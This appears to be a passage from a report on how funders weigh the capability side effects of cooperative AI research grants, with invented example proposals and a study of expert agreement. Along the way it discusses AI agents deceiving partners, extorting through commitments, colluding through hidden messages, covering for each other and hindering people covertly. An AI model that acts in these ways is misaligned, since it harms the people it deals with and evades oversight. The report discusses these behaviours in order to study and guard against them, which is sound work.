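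If delaying a leading company's main training run by six weeks changes the date by two or three days, a small cooperation project that adds a point or two to one model's benchmark scores probably changes it by much less. This supports Christiano's view of the typical safety project. The comparison is less reassuring for a published method, which, like a waiting period, can affect every later model, and at several companies at once. So the 2-to-3-day estimate is a useful yardstick for a one-off change at a single developer, but not an upper limit on the effect of a small team's idea.

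The harm from losing a day also depends on when it is lost, so two projects that bring advanced AI forward by the same amount could do different amounts of harm. Christiano argues that bringing forward the excitement around ChatGPT by a week did not do major harm, partly because so little work to reduce AI risk was happening each week in 2018. By the same reasoning, losing a day now does more harm if more people are working to prepare. It would do still more in the last months before dangerous systems arrive, when Christiano expects safety research to be most productive.

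## What do funders of cooperative AI ask of a proposal today?

Applicants for a cooperative AI grant must argue that their work would not happen soon anyway and, in some calls, that it will do more good than harm. But neither the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 guidelines nor the $10 million call it launched with partners in June 2026 requires a separate statement about general capabilities.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation's criteria

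The Cooperative AI Foundation, which has a $15 million commitment from the donor Macroscopic Ventures, judges research by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. Important work is likely to help make advanced AI more cooperative for everyone's benefit, so a result that impresses specialists can still score poorly. Neglected work is unlikely to happen without the foundation's support, which counts against problems that several groups are already trying to solve. Tractable work is in an area where progress is feasible.

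A project could meet all three criteria and still help someone build an AI system that is better at deceiving. The foundation therefore also looks for differential progress, meaning that research should advance cooperative capabilities much further than dual-use capabilities, which may not reliably improve welfare. It defines cooperative capabilities as those that "lead to increases in social welfare in a wide range of environments".

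The reference to social welfare includes people outside an agreement, so skill at fixing prices would not qualify, however well the sellers cooperated. But the foundation doesn't list which environments count or set a limit on dual-use progress, so reviewers have to use their judgement.

*Assessment Criteria* lists five criteria for the foundation's 2025 grants: impact, tractability, neglectedness, risk and cost-effectiveness. The first three correspond to the original three. Under risk, reviewers consider whether a project might do harm, for example by contributing to more dangerous AI systems, and whether the applicants are managing that possibility. A reviewer could reasonably count a gain in general capabilities as a risk, but the criterion doesn't mention general capabilities, so an applicant could respond by discussing only misuse.

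The foundation's *Proposal Writing Guidelines* also tell applicants to make clear that they expect the overall effect on society to be positive. Because this requirement concerns the net effect, a team that expects a large benefit can meet it without estimating the project's capabilities externalities.

### Two different comparisons

Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 framework compares progress on safety with progress on general capabilities, while the foundation compares cooperative capabilities with dual-use ones, so a project can pass one test and fail the other.

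Suppose a team writes software that lets AI agents make binding commitments. In one version, an agent can bind itself alone. In the other, a commitment takes effect only if every agent it affects has signed. The team doesn't train any models. These are invented results:

| Measure | No software | One agent signs | All affected agents sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas that end in cooperation | 40% | 70% | 65% |
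| Threats that extract a payment | 10% | 45% | 10% |
| Score on a general planning test | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Both versions pass the 2022 test, because they improve cooperation without changing general capability. The version with one signature fails the foundation's test, because it helps extortion at least as much as it helps cooperation. A funder would have no reason to prefer either version based on the planning score, but the results for threats are clearly better for the one that everyone has to sign.

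It is less clear whether a project can fail the 2022 test and pass the foundation's. Suppose a team trains an agent to notice when it has misunderstood a partner, and the agent also gets better at reading long documents. The project might fail the 2022 test because it improves a general capability, but pass the foundation's because reading long documents isn't especially useful for deception. But deceiving people well requires keeping track of what each of them has been told, and if "dual-use" is interpreted broadly enough, it covers almost every general capability.

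The foundation's explanation supports the broad reading. One of its examples of the danger is the alignment problem, in which differences between an AI's goals and people's become more dangerous as the AI becomes more intelligent. On that reading, a large gain in general capabilities would count against a project under both tests. Applicants can avoid the ambiguity by reporting results on general benchmarks and tests of misuse separately.

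### Research on whether differential progress is possible

In *Research Grants 2025*, the foundation gave high priority to two research areas, cooperation-relevant capabilities and propensities. Its guidance for the first, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, invites research on how far it is possible to develop beneficial cooperative capabilities ahead of harmful ones. Such research could assess whether a particular capability helps or harms cooperation overall, or only in certain settings.

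The foundation therefore asks applicants to contribute to differential progress, even though it treats the extent to which this is possible as an open question. These positions are consistent because a team can have good reasons to expect differential progress from one narrow project. But reviewers should be wary of an applicant who is very confident about it.

The foundation expects to fund research on how these capabilities arise only if it aims at general conclusions about cause and effect. Correlations across existing models would not be enough. A team could train copies of one model on different cooperative skills, such as explaining its needs or predicting a partner's choices, and then test how well each copy deceives when told to. If only training in prediction improved deception, and the result held for several models, funders would have a reason to treat the two skills differently.

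The foundation also says it is particularly likely to fund definitions and metrics that separate desirable capabilities, or desirable uses of them, from undesirable ones. A test of whether a model can work out its partner's priorities gives an honest trader and a cheat the same score. A better test would have one version in which the model can use what it learns to propose a good trade, and another in which it can use that knowledge to mislead its partner. If training raised only the score on the first version, that would be evidence of differential progress.

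In the second version, a model that is free to be honest may score low because it has little propensity to mislead, even if it has the capability. To measure the capability, the team has to instruct the model to mislead and check that it is trying to.

Some of the foundation's other rules affect capabilities externalities only indirectly. Its *Guidelines for Benchmarks and Evaluations* (2025) require applicants to explain why AI progress won't quickly bring models close to the maximum score. This requirement is weaker than a check on how closely scores correlate with general capabilities. The foundation suggests a sliding scale of difficulty, but a mathematics test with increasingly hard questions would have one and still track general capability almost perfectly.

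In its *Technical and Methodological Guidelines*, the foundation says it is unlikely to fund training in which agents share rewards or pursue their joint welfare. It wants methods that work for self-interested agents and don't require control over how every agent is trained. This would probably rule out the invented negotiation project assessed with the x-risk sheet, whether or not the training improved planning, because that project rewarded both agents for the combined value of their deal.

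### The June 2026 call

The foundation's latest call is larger and has a narrower focus. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers grants of up to $1 million for research on the risks of large groups of interacting agents that belong to different people or organisations. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic funder and ARIA is a British government research agency. Google's charitable arm also supports the call.

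Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* rules out funding for work that mainly aims to make agents more capable, individually or collectively, without a clear safety motivation. This includes work on general cooperative capabilities. A project is "out of scope regardless of framing" if its main contribution is a system that performs a task better and the safety analysis is secondary or was added afterwards.

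This rule is useful and stricter than anything in the 2025 guidelines. But it applies to a project's main purpose and contribution, and a capabilities externality is by definition a side effect. The rule would not exclude a method that greatly improves planning if the team proposing it had a sincere safety motivation and a serious safety analysis.

The published selection criteria would not require the team to mention the improvement either. The foundation's own page for the call, also titled *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, lists eight considerations, including scientific quality, potential impact, feasibility and cost. The list does not include differential progress or harmful side effects. The closest consideration is "philanthropic fit", which is whether some failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. That is mainly a test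 of neglectedness, and it applies to the project's intended result. A company might have no interest in a study of conflict between rival firms' agents but a strong interest in the software the researchers built to run it.

One of the call's priorities is realistic, reproducible test environments in which leading models interact over long periods, with tools, memory and budgets. The funders want these environments to be safe and secure, so that researchers can study dangerous group behaviour while keeping it contained. But an environment realistic enough to test agents may also be good for training them, and the funders welcome open tools. Other researchers soon built on Liu and colleagues' game-training code, which suggests that applicants should say who else might use their environment and for what.

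Dual-use capabilities are more prominent in the call's research agenda than in its selection criteria. The funders want ways for agents to make commitments that depend on other agents' commitments, defences against threats, and methods for detecting collusion, including hidden messages. Because of these topics, many applicants will probably discuss misuse, even though nobody requires a statement about it.

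The call also excludes training individual agents to be more cooperative if the researchers test them only alone or in pairs. A project on cooperative dispositions might therefore be ineligible even if its capabilities externality is small.

### Other funders of AI safety research

The clearest exclusion in a general AI safety call came from *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a programme worth $20 million over two years. The US National Science Foundation ran it with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. They excluded proposals that would improve safety mainly through better performance on standard measures, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. This is close to question 14 of the x-risk sheet, which asks whether safety improves as a consequence of capabilities.

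Applicants also had to include four labelled sections on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and how they would validate the results. The agency returned proposals without review if a section was missing. None of the four sections was about capability side effects, so a project that directly improved both safety and accuracy could qualify without discussing the accuracy gain. The programme's last deadline was in January 2024.

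SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks that began in March 2024, had a rule more like the one Ren and colleagues would want. Entrants had to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities" so that the prizes would not encourage general advances in capabilities, according to *USD250k in Prizes: SafeBench Competition Announcement*. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, organised the competition, so the rule is not much evidence that his framework had spread. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that Schmidt Sciences sponsored SafeBench and that eight of nearly a hundred entries won prizes. However, Schmidt Sciences' own 2026 call has no equivalent rule for benchmarks.

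Two other funders include no such criterion in their main calls. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in 21 areas. In the call, Open Philanthropy explains at length which risks worry it, but doesn't ask applicants how their work might advance general capabilities. It lists eligibility conditions for each area in a separate guide.

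*Safety Research Grants*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, has four criteria: relevance, feasibility, construct validity, and simplicity and generality. Construct validity means that a test measures what its designers say it measures, so a reviewer could use this criterion to reject a cooperation benchmark that mostly measures reasoning. The last criterion favours methods that are easy to use in many settings, which is sensible for a safety method but also means that any accidental capability gain would spread more easily.

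### When applicants describe capabilities work as safety work

Ren and colleagues blame safetywashing on the incentive to win grants and on "safety by association", in which people assume that anything from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher is safety work. They say some papers are "one reframing and a new author list away" from being ordinary capabilities papers.

They don't estimate how often this happens in grant applications, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's experience doesn't answer the question. In *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, the foundation reports that a large majority of its 2024 proposals were out of scope. It attributed this to its own failure to explain what it wanted, not to misleading applications. It funded only three projects that year and spent less than half its grant budget, so it was at least willing to leave money unspent when proposals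 fell short.

A funder could make reframing harder by asking for one paragraph that describes the method without its purpose. The negotiation team would write that two copies of a language model exchange up to ten messages and that reinforcement learning rewards them for the combined value of their deal. The funder could send this paragraph, without names, to someone who works on general capabilities and ask whether they would use the result. A "yes" would identify a proposal that needs a closer look, though it wouldn't show how large the externality is.

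For projects that train models, the funder could also require a before-and-after test with a control. For a small model, the eight training runs and eight controls estimated earlier would take about 770 chip-hours, which would cost less than $4,000 even at $5 per chip-hour. Staff time and benchmarks would add to this, but the foundation's median grant is close to £150,000, so a typical grant could cover the full cost.

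The funder should put the details in the grant agreement, because informal norms are weak. Ren and colleagues give the example of research on whether image classifiers still work on corrupted pictures. Early researchers proposed metrics that controlled for general capability, but later researchers drifted towards metrics more closely correlated with it. Before training begins, an agreement could name the starting model, the benchmarks and the largest acceptable capability gain.

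A funder could also link the test to payment by releasing a project's second-year money only after seeing the capability results. Schmidt Sciences already pays for large projects one year at a time, with later payments depending partly on progress. Linking payment to the results would give the team a reason to find a small capability gain, so someone else should run the benchmarks.

The obvious requirement for benchmark projects is to report the capabilities correlation of every new safety test, as Ren and colleagues recommend. The funder should also ask for the uncertainty interval, since a low correlation across eight models means very little.

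Asking all of this of every applicant would be excessive. The Cooperative AI Foundation found reviewing expensive even when it funded few projects, and it now starts with proposals of at most two pages. At that stage, it could ask for a sentence or two naming the most likely capability gain and who would want it. Only the few teams it invites to submit a full proposal would need to plan the measurements, and purely theoretical projects could give a written analysis instead.

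## How do typical cooperation proposals compare under a full assessment?

A funder using all of these methods has to decide which to apply first and what to do when their results conflict. The seven-step procedure below was developed for this report. It combines elements of the 2022 questionnaire, the 2024 correlation study, the training comparisons and funders' own criteria, but nobody has tested whether the whole procedure leads to better grants.

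### The combined procedure

1. State the benefit and the capability at issue. The team names who will be safer and which general ability is most likely to improve. "Better cooperation" is too vague to test. "Fewer breakdowns when agents with different owners negotiate" and "planning ten steps ahead" can each have a score.
2. Answer the x-risk sheet's questions about the safety-capabilities balance, worded as predictions that someone could later check.
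3. Look up any known correlation between the property and general capability. If it is high, ordinary progress may deliver the benefit without the project.
4. If the project will train a model, plan a before-and-after test with a control, and set the largest acceptable capability gain.
5. Examine dual use by asking who gains from the skill, who is excluded, and whether it works without the other party's consent.
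6. Estimate separately how much sooner the benefit and the capability gain will arrive because of the project.
7. Fund the project, change it, stage it or decline it.

The early steps take little effort because they mostly involve reading and writing, so a funder can apply them to every application and keep the later steps for a shortlist. This matters when there are many applicants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for 14 places.

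A funder should accept a project as it stands if the likely side effects are small compared with the benefit, and change it if a safer design would keep most of the benefit. Declining makes sense when the benefit would arrive soon anyway or is too small to justify the risk.

Staging means paying for an early test and continuing only if the result is good. An invented example shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose a project's benefit is worth 10 units, but it may have a side effect that does 20 units of harm. An early test costs 1 unit, catches 80% of harmful projects and wrongly stops 10% of harmless ones. If $p$ is the chance that the project is harmful, the expected values are

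$$\text{fund at once} = 10 - 20p, \qquad \text{stage} = 8 - 11p, \qquad \text{decline} = 0$$

| Chance of harm | Fund at once | Stage | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 6.9 | 0 |
| 40% | 2 | 3.6 | 0 |
| 80% | −6 | −0.8 | 0 |

Staging is the best choice when the chance of harm is between about 22% and 73%. Below that range, the test costs more than it saves, so a funder who stages every project out of caution will waste money and stop some good work. The calculation assumes that stopping the project prevents the harm, but stopping the grant achieves little if the team publishes its method before the test.

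The Cooperative AI Foundation's June 2026 call offers grants of two sizes, up to $300,000 and up to $1 million. A funder with a similar arrangement could pay for the test with a smaller grant and the full project with a larger one.

The five proposals below are invented so that each has a definite design, but they resemble research the Cooperative AI Foundation has funded. The foundation publishes about a paragraph on each grant, which is too little to judge the real projects, so the decisions apply only to the invented versions.

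### Training negotiators by self-play

The proposal is the negotiation project used earlier to illustrate the x-risk sheet. The project rewards two agents for the combined value of their deal. The team would start from a raw model and release the training environment.

Practice at games has improved the general reasoning of raw models, so some capability gain is likely. Negotiating skill is also likely to improve without the project, because more capable models already tend to get better prices and companies that sell AI agents want good negotiators. If these companies will soon produce both the skill and the capability gain, the project adds little benefit or harm, and a charity should decline it because it has better uses for its money.

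None of the Cooperative AI Foundation's published summaries describes a project quite like this. The closest is Finale Doshi-Velez's project at Harvard on negotiations in humanitarian crises, which recently received a grant of $213,707. The project uses reinforcement learning to find strategies for building coalitions, and language models to extract the important facts from case files. It will test the method on lay users in made-up scenarios and then on teams of frontline negotiators.

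This design has two advantages over the invented one. The learning happens in a coalition-building game, and the language models handle documents, so there is less reason to expect the project to produce a more capable general model. Relief workers are also a small market, so companies may never build the tool for them. Misuse would be the main concern, since an armed group could use the same strategies to build a coalition that blocks aid.

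### Fine-tuning a disposition to help

This team would train an existing model to share information with agents it has never encountered. The training examples would show a model answering requests promptly even when it gains nothing.

The Cooperative AI Foundation has supported related research with a £74,344 grant for Mia Taylor's project at the Center on Long-Term Risk. The project concerns goals that take other agents' preferences into account, including spite. According to the foundation, Taylor is studying whether a model that has seen more behaviour consistent with such a goal is more likely to acquire the goal in later reinforcement learning. The purpose is to find training methods that select for cooperative dispositions.

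The invented project looks unlikely to improve the model's capabilities, because the model can already answer questions and only has to do so more often. Hsing and colleagues made agents much more cooperative and detected no gain in programming ability, though their test could have missed a modest one. The known correlation between sharing and general capability is too uncertain to help predict whether capabilities would improve.

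The project is worth more if it focuses on cooperation between strangers' agents, because companies will probably train copies of their own model to help one another anyway.

Dual use is harder to assess. A helpful agent might cover up for another, and someone could use research into how training produces social goals to make an agent spiteful instead. Spite can make a threat credible. In the worked example of extortion, A loses 1 by carrying out a threat that makes B lose 4, so B may doubt that A will do it. If A valued each unit of B's loss at more than a quarter of a unit of its own payoff, it would carry out the threat willingly and would need no commitment device.

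The decision is to run this project in stages. The team could begin with a small model and a matched control, and test how both treat customers and supervisors as well as partners.

### A benchmark that separates propensity from competence

In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation awarded $347,424 to Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman at the University of Michigan to standardise the evaluation of cooperativeness. Their metrics focus on outcomes, crediting an agent both for its regard for others' welfare and for its creativity and competence in promoting that welfare. This is sensible for assessing how well an agent's partners will fare, but a more capable agent can score higher without being more inclined to cooperate.

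The invented proposal would report the two separately. Each task would have one version in which the instructions tell the model to help, to show whether it can, and another in which they leave the choice to the model. The propensity score would be the share of tasks in which the model helps unprompted, out of those in which it helps when told to. Two invented models show what a combined score hides:

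| Model | Helps when told | Helps unprompted | Propensity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 50% |
| Y | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 80% |

X helps slightly more often, but Y uses much more of the ability it has. The comparison is still not quite fair, because Y's 50 tasks are probably the easier ones, and noticing a chance to help may take less skill in an easy task. The team should also compare the models on the tasks that both can do.

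The project trains nothing, so any capability gain would come from people trying to raise their scores. A competition shows how much effort a benchmark can attract. The foundation paid $134,175 for a contest in 2023, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, in which agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. It drew 672 submissions from 117 teams with a prize pool of only $10,000. If scores in such a contest depend mainly on planning, the funder is in effect rewarding better planning.

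That is a good reason to fund the version that separates propensity from competence. The funder should require the team to report the correlation between its propensity score and general capability, with an uncertainty interval.

### Better modelling of other agents

The proposal is to train a language model to predict what its partners believe and want after a short conversation. The team expects this to reduce misunderstandings.

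The foundation's grants on this subject differ so much that the label alone tells an assessor very little:

- Eugene Vinitsky at New York University received $150,974 for work on agents that learn the conventions and preferences of new partners from a few interactions. The tests use the game *Welfare Diplomacy* and include partners that try to exploit the agent.
- Akbir Khan at University College London received £10,000 to study opponent shaping, in which an agent acts so as to guide what its opponents learn. The aim is to lead everyone to better outcomes.
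- Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford received $500,000 to model how people judge whether one agent has helped or hindered another. Their hypothesis is that people consider both what the agent caused and what its actions reveal about its intentions.
- Joseph Halpern at Cornell received $123,682 to define intention, including intentions that a group shares, and to design ways for agents to reward or punish one another according to how reliably they signal theirs.

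Opponent shaping has the most obvious risk of misuse, since an agent that can guide its opponent's learning towards a fair outcome might also guide it towards an unfair one. A definition of intention doesn't make any model more capable, and it could help investigators tell a lie from an error. The Stanford models could help a supervisor notice when an agent is hindering someone, but an agent with access to them might learn to hinder people without appearing to.

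The invented proposal is closest to Vinitsky's research, but it would build the skill into a general language model. A capability gain is plausible because training on a cooperative card game made one model better at tracking events in long texts. Companies also want assistants that understand their users, so they will probably produce much of the benefit anyway. The main worry is that the skill would help a deceiver.

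The funder should ask for a different design. The team could train a separate model that warns people when two agents have misunderstood each other, so that the agents themselves don't gain the skill. Or it could only measure existing models. *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (Tilli and Eddington, 2025) describes a project of this second kind that investigated how accurately language models can assess their own knowledge and predict the knowledge of others.

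### Formal work on commitments and institutions

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and the other players respond to it. In 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes at Harvard $140,000 to develop algorithms that learn strategies for the leader. The aim is to use the leader's commitment to promote cooperation among the other players. The leader can be the designer of the game or an agent playing it. The invented proposal is similar, but its team would also write software that lets real agents make commitments.

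The effect of such an algorithm depends on what it maximises. The table returns to the worked example of A and B, with A as the leader:

| Outcome | A | B | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments, both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A promises to cooperate if B does | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| A then threatens B, and B pays | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

An algorithm that maximises A's payoff will choose the threat. One that maximises the sum of both parties' payoffs will rank the promise and the threat equally. One that maximises their product, which economists call Nash welfare, will choose the promise, because the product is zero when either party gets nothing. Another of the foundation's grants, $233,264 to Ariel Procaccia at Harvard, supports research on using Nash welfare or voting to choose policies for AI systems that serve a group.

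Maximizing Nash welfare protects only the people whose payoffs are included in the calculation. An algorithm that maximized the product of two sellers' profits would fix prices, so an assessor has to check whether the calculation also includes the customers' payoffs.

The theory deserves funding because it is unlikely to improve a general language model, and companies have little reason to study rules that protect everyone affected by an agreement. Funding for the software should wait until a simulation shows that it helps honest agents more than extortionists. Some of the software may also be unnecessary. According to Granted AI, a grant database, the June 2026 call excludes projects that apply standard commitment or identity mechanisms to AI agents without addressing a problem specific to them.

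### The five proposals side by side

| Proposal | Likely capability gain | Risk of misuse | Decision | Main reason | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiators trained by self-play | Moderate in a raw model, small in a finished one | Moderate | Decline | Companies will probably build them anyway | Users whom no company serves |
| A disposition to help | Small | Moderate | Stage | Its effect on outsiders is unknown | A small trial in which trained agents treat outsiders fairly, or one in which they hide mistakes |
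| A benchmark for propensity | Small | Small | Fund | It trains no model and makes other projects easier to assess | A propensity score that closely follows capability across about fifty models |
| Modelling other agents | Moderate | High | Change | The skill also helps a deceiver | Trained copies that deceive no better than a control when told to |
| Commitments and institutions | Very small | High if one agent can commit alone | Fund the theory, stage the software | Companies have little reason to protect third parties | A simulation in which the software makes threats more profitable |

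In all of these cases, the decision depends more on misuse and on whether the benefit would come without the project than on the capability gain. Measured gains from cooperation training have been small or uncertain, and a small project's effect on the pace of AI is probably tiny. A proposal for a new way to train large models on many kinds of task would be different, because the capability gain could be large and spread widely. The decision would then depend heavily on how much weight the funder gives to that gain.

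The decision to decline the negotiator proposal is the easiest to dispute because it relies on a guess about what companies will do. They may train agents to win negotiations without caring how many break down. A team that could show this was happening would have a much better case.

### Improving a proposal

The simplest change is to study existing models instead of training new ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $450,000 to Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine for a project whose plans include a benchmark of negotiation, deception, moral reasoning and modelling other agents in conversation. The negotiation team could use a test like this to find out why deals fail. If models already find good offers but hide their priorities, training them to plan better wouldn't solve the problem. However, measuring a failure doesn't show how to correct it.

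A second change is to target propensity instead of capability, for example by training only honesty in a negotiator that is already skilled. The team would still need a control to show that this had reduced the capability gain.

Projects on communication between agents can often work on detecting collusion instead of building new private channels. One of the foundation's 2026 fellows will study the circuits inside models that let agents coordinate covertly, and another will build a test environment with decoy agents that probe for collusion. Such research can still teach a colluder what to avoid, but it mainly helps catch collusion, whereas a new private channel mainly makes secrecy easier.

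Teams can also publish their results without the training code. Researchers already restrict releases for various reasons. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) share *TASTE*, a test of how well AI models judge safety research proposals, only with safety researchers who request it. Sherburn (2026) withholds the tasks in *TasteVal*, a test of how well models choose experiments, to keep them out of training data.

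The formula for the counterfactual effect gives a rough estimate of what withholding the code achieves. In the earlier example, a method worth 2 points reached 30% of developers six months sooner, an effect of 3.6 point-months. If other developers need three months to rebuild the code, the method reaches them only three months sooner, and the effect falls to 1.8 point-months. But safety researchers would lose the same three months, so the benefit would fall too. Giving them the code on request avoids most of that loss, provided someone is willing to decide who qualifies. Withholding the code also makes errors harder to find, and it doesn't stop the idea from spreading if the published paper explains it well.

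Research teams could improve their assessments with almost no extra work by reporting capability gains as well as losses. Safety researchers often run general benchmarks to check that a method hasn't damaged the model. Anthropic, in work on AI agents that search for ways to correct alignment failures, describes the usual routine as checking that a fix works in new situations "without eroding general capability". A team that runs this check already has the data to report a gain.

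### Would two assessors agree?

The sympathetic and sceptical assessors of the negotiation project were invented, but real safety researchers also disagree about proposals. The most relevant evidence comes from *TASTE*, in which Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals for safety research. They recruited ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, to score the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study measured how often members of one pair preferred the same proposal as members of the other.

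| Judgements compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |

The researchers as a group agreed about as often as they would have by chance (50%), and discussion alone did not help. Only the confident judgements made after discussion were clearly better than chance, and they were less than a fifth of the total.

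Baig and colleagues built the final test from pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and gave scores at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs. Combining scores from different people, they estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full.

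The 77% therefore applies to fairly clear cases. A funder also has to decide unclear ones, where these researchers did little better than chance. Real reviewers might do better because they usually have more time. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that each researcher spent about ten minutes on a proposal, including discussion.

AI models are not yet a good substitute for the experts. The best model in the August 2026 study, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way because there were so few pairs. General ability doesn't seem to be enough. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both are among the best models on general tests of agents. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*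 (November 2026) reports a rerun with three newer models, in which the two besides Astra scored near chance.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair, because the researchers had discussed their answers and the models had not. Replying to a comment on this, a co-author accepted that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their answers. But more thinking time reliably helped only Fable 5, so more deliberation may not be enough for models to match the researchers.

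Each proposal answered a question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. The instructions told the judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 percentage points. A model used to screen grant applications might similarly favour those that repeat the language of the funder's call, which would reward safetywashing.

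Models do much better when an experiment can show who was right. Sherburn gave models and 24 human experts fixed research problems, and a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same results (interval 1.15 to 4.37). This suggests using AI to help design a project's before-and-after test but leaving the funding decision to people.

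*TASTE* measures overall judgement of research, and nobody has run a similar study of externality ratings. Assessors might agree more often on narrow factual questions, such as whether a project trains a model or releases its code. They might agree less often on how far a skill will spread, because few have had such a prediction checked.

In the forum discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter objected that the study was almost the same as a benchmark for research judgement in general, which Anthropic could use to improve its models. The author replied that if training towards one such benchmark transferred well to other kinds of research, models would probably be much stronger already. The author also expected safety researchers to make more use of the method for collecting expert judgements than capabilities researchers would, and thought capabilities researchers might discover it anyway. But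 the author conceded that a large collection of similar benchmarks could help developers find training methods that do transfer.

Both sides understood the project but disagreed about how well a skill transfers and what other people would do. These are also the main uncertainties about cooperation projects.

The causes of disagreement in the study suggest how a funder could respond. Baig and colleagues attributed 23% of disagreements to misreading or confusing text, which clearer proposals and a second reading would reduce. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. An early experiment could settle some of these disagreements, which is a good reason to run a project in stages. A further 21% arose because researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. Experiments can't resolve this difference, so the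 funder has to choose the weights and state them openly.

Two assessors should therefore answer the first six steps separately, record how confident they are, and only then compare notes. A funder can check how well this works with Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement that allows for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two assessors each rate 50 proposals and each finds a large externality in 10 of them, but only five proposals are in both sets of 10. They agree on 40 of the 50 proposals, or 80%. Two people who each chose 10 proposals at random would agree on 68% on average, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.38.
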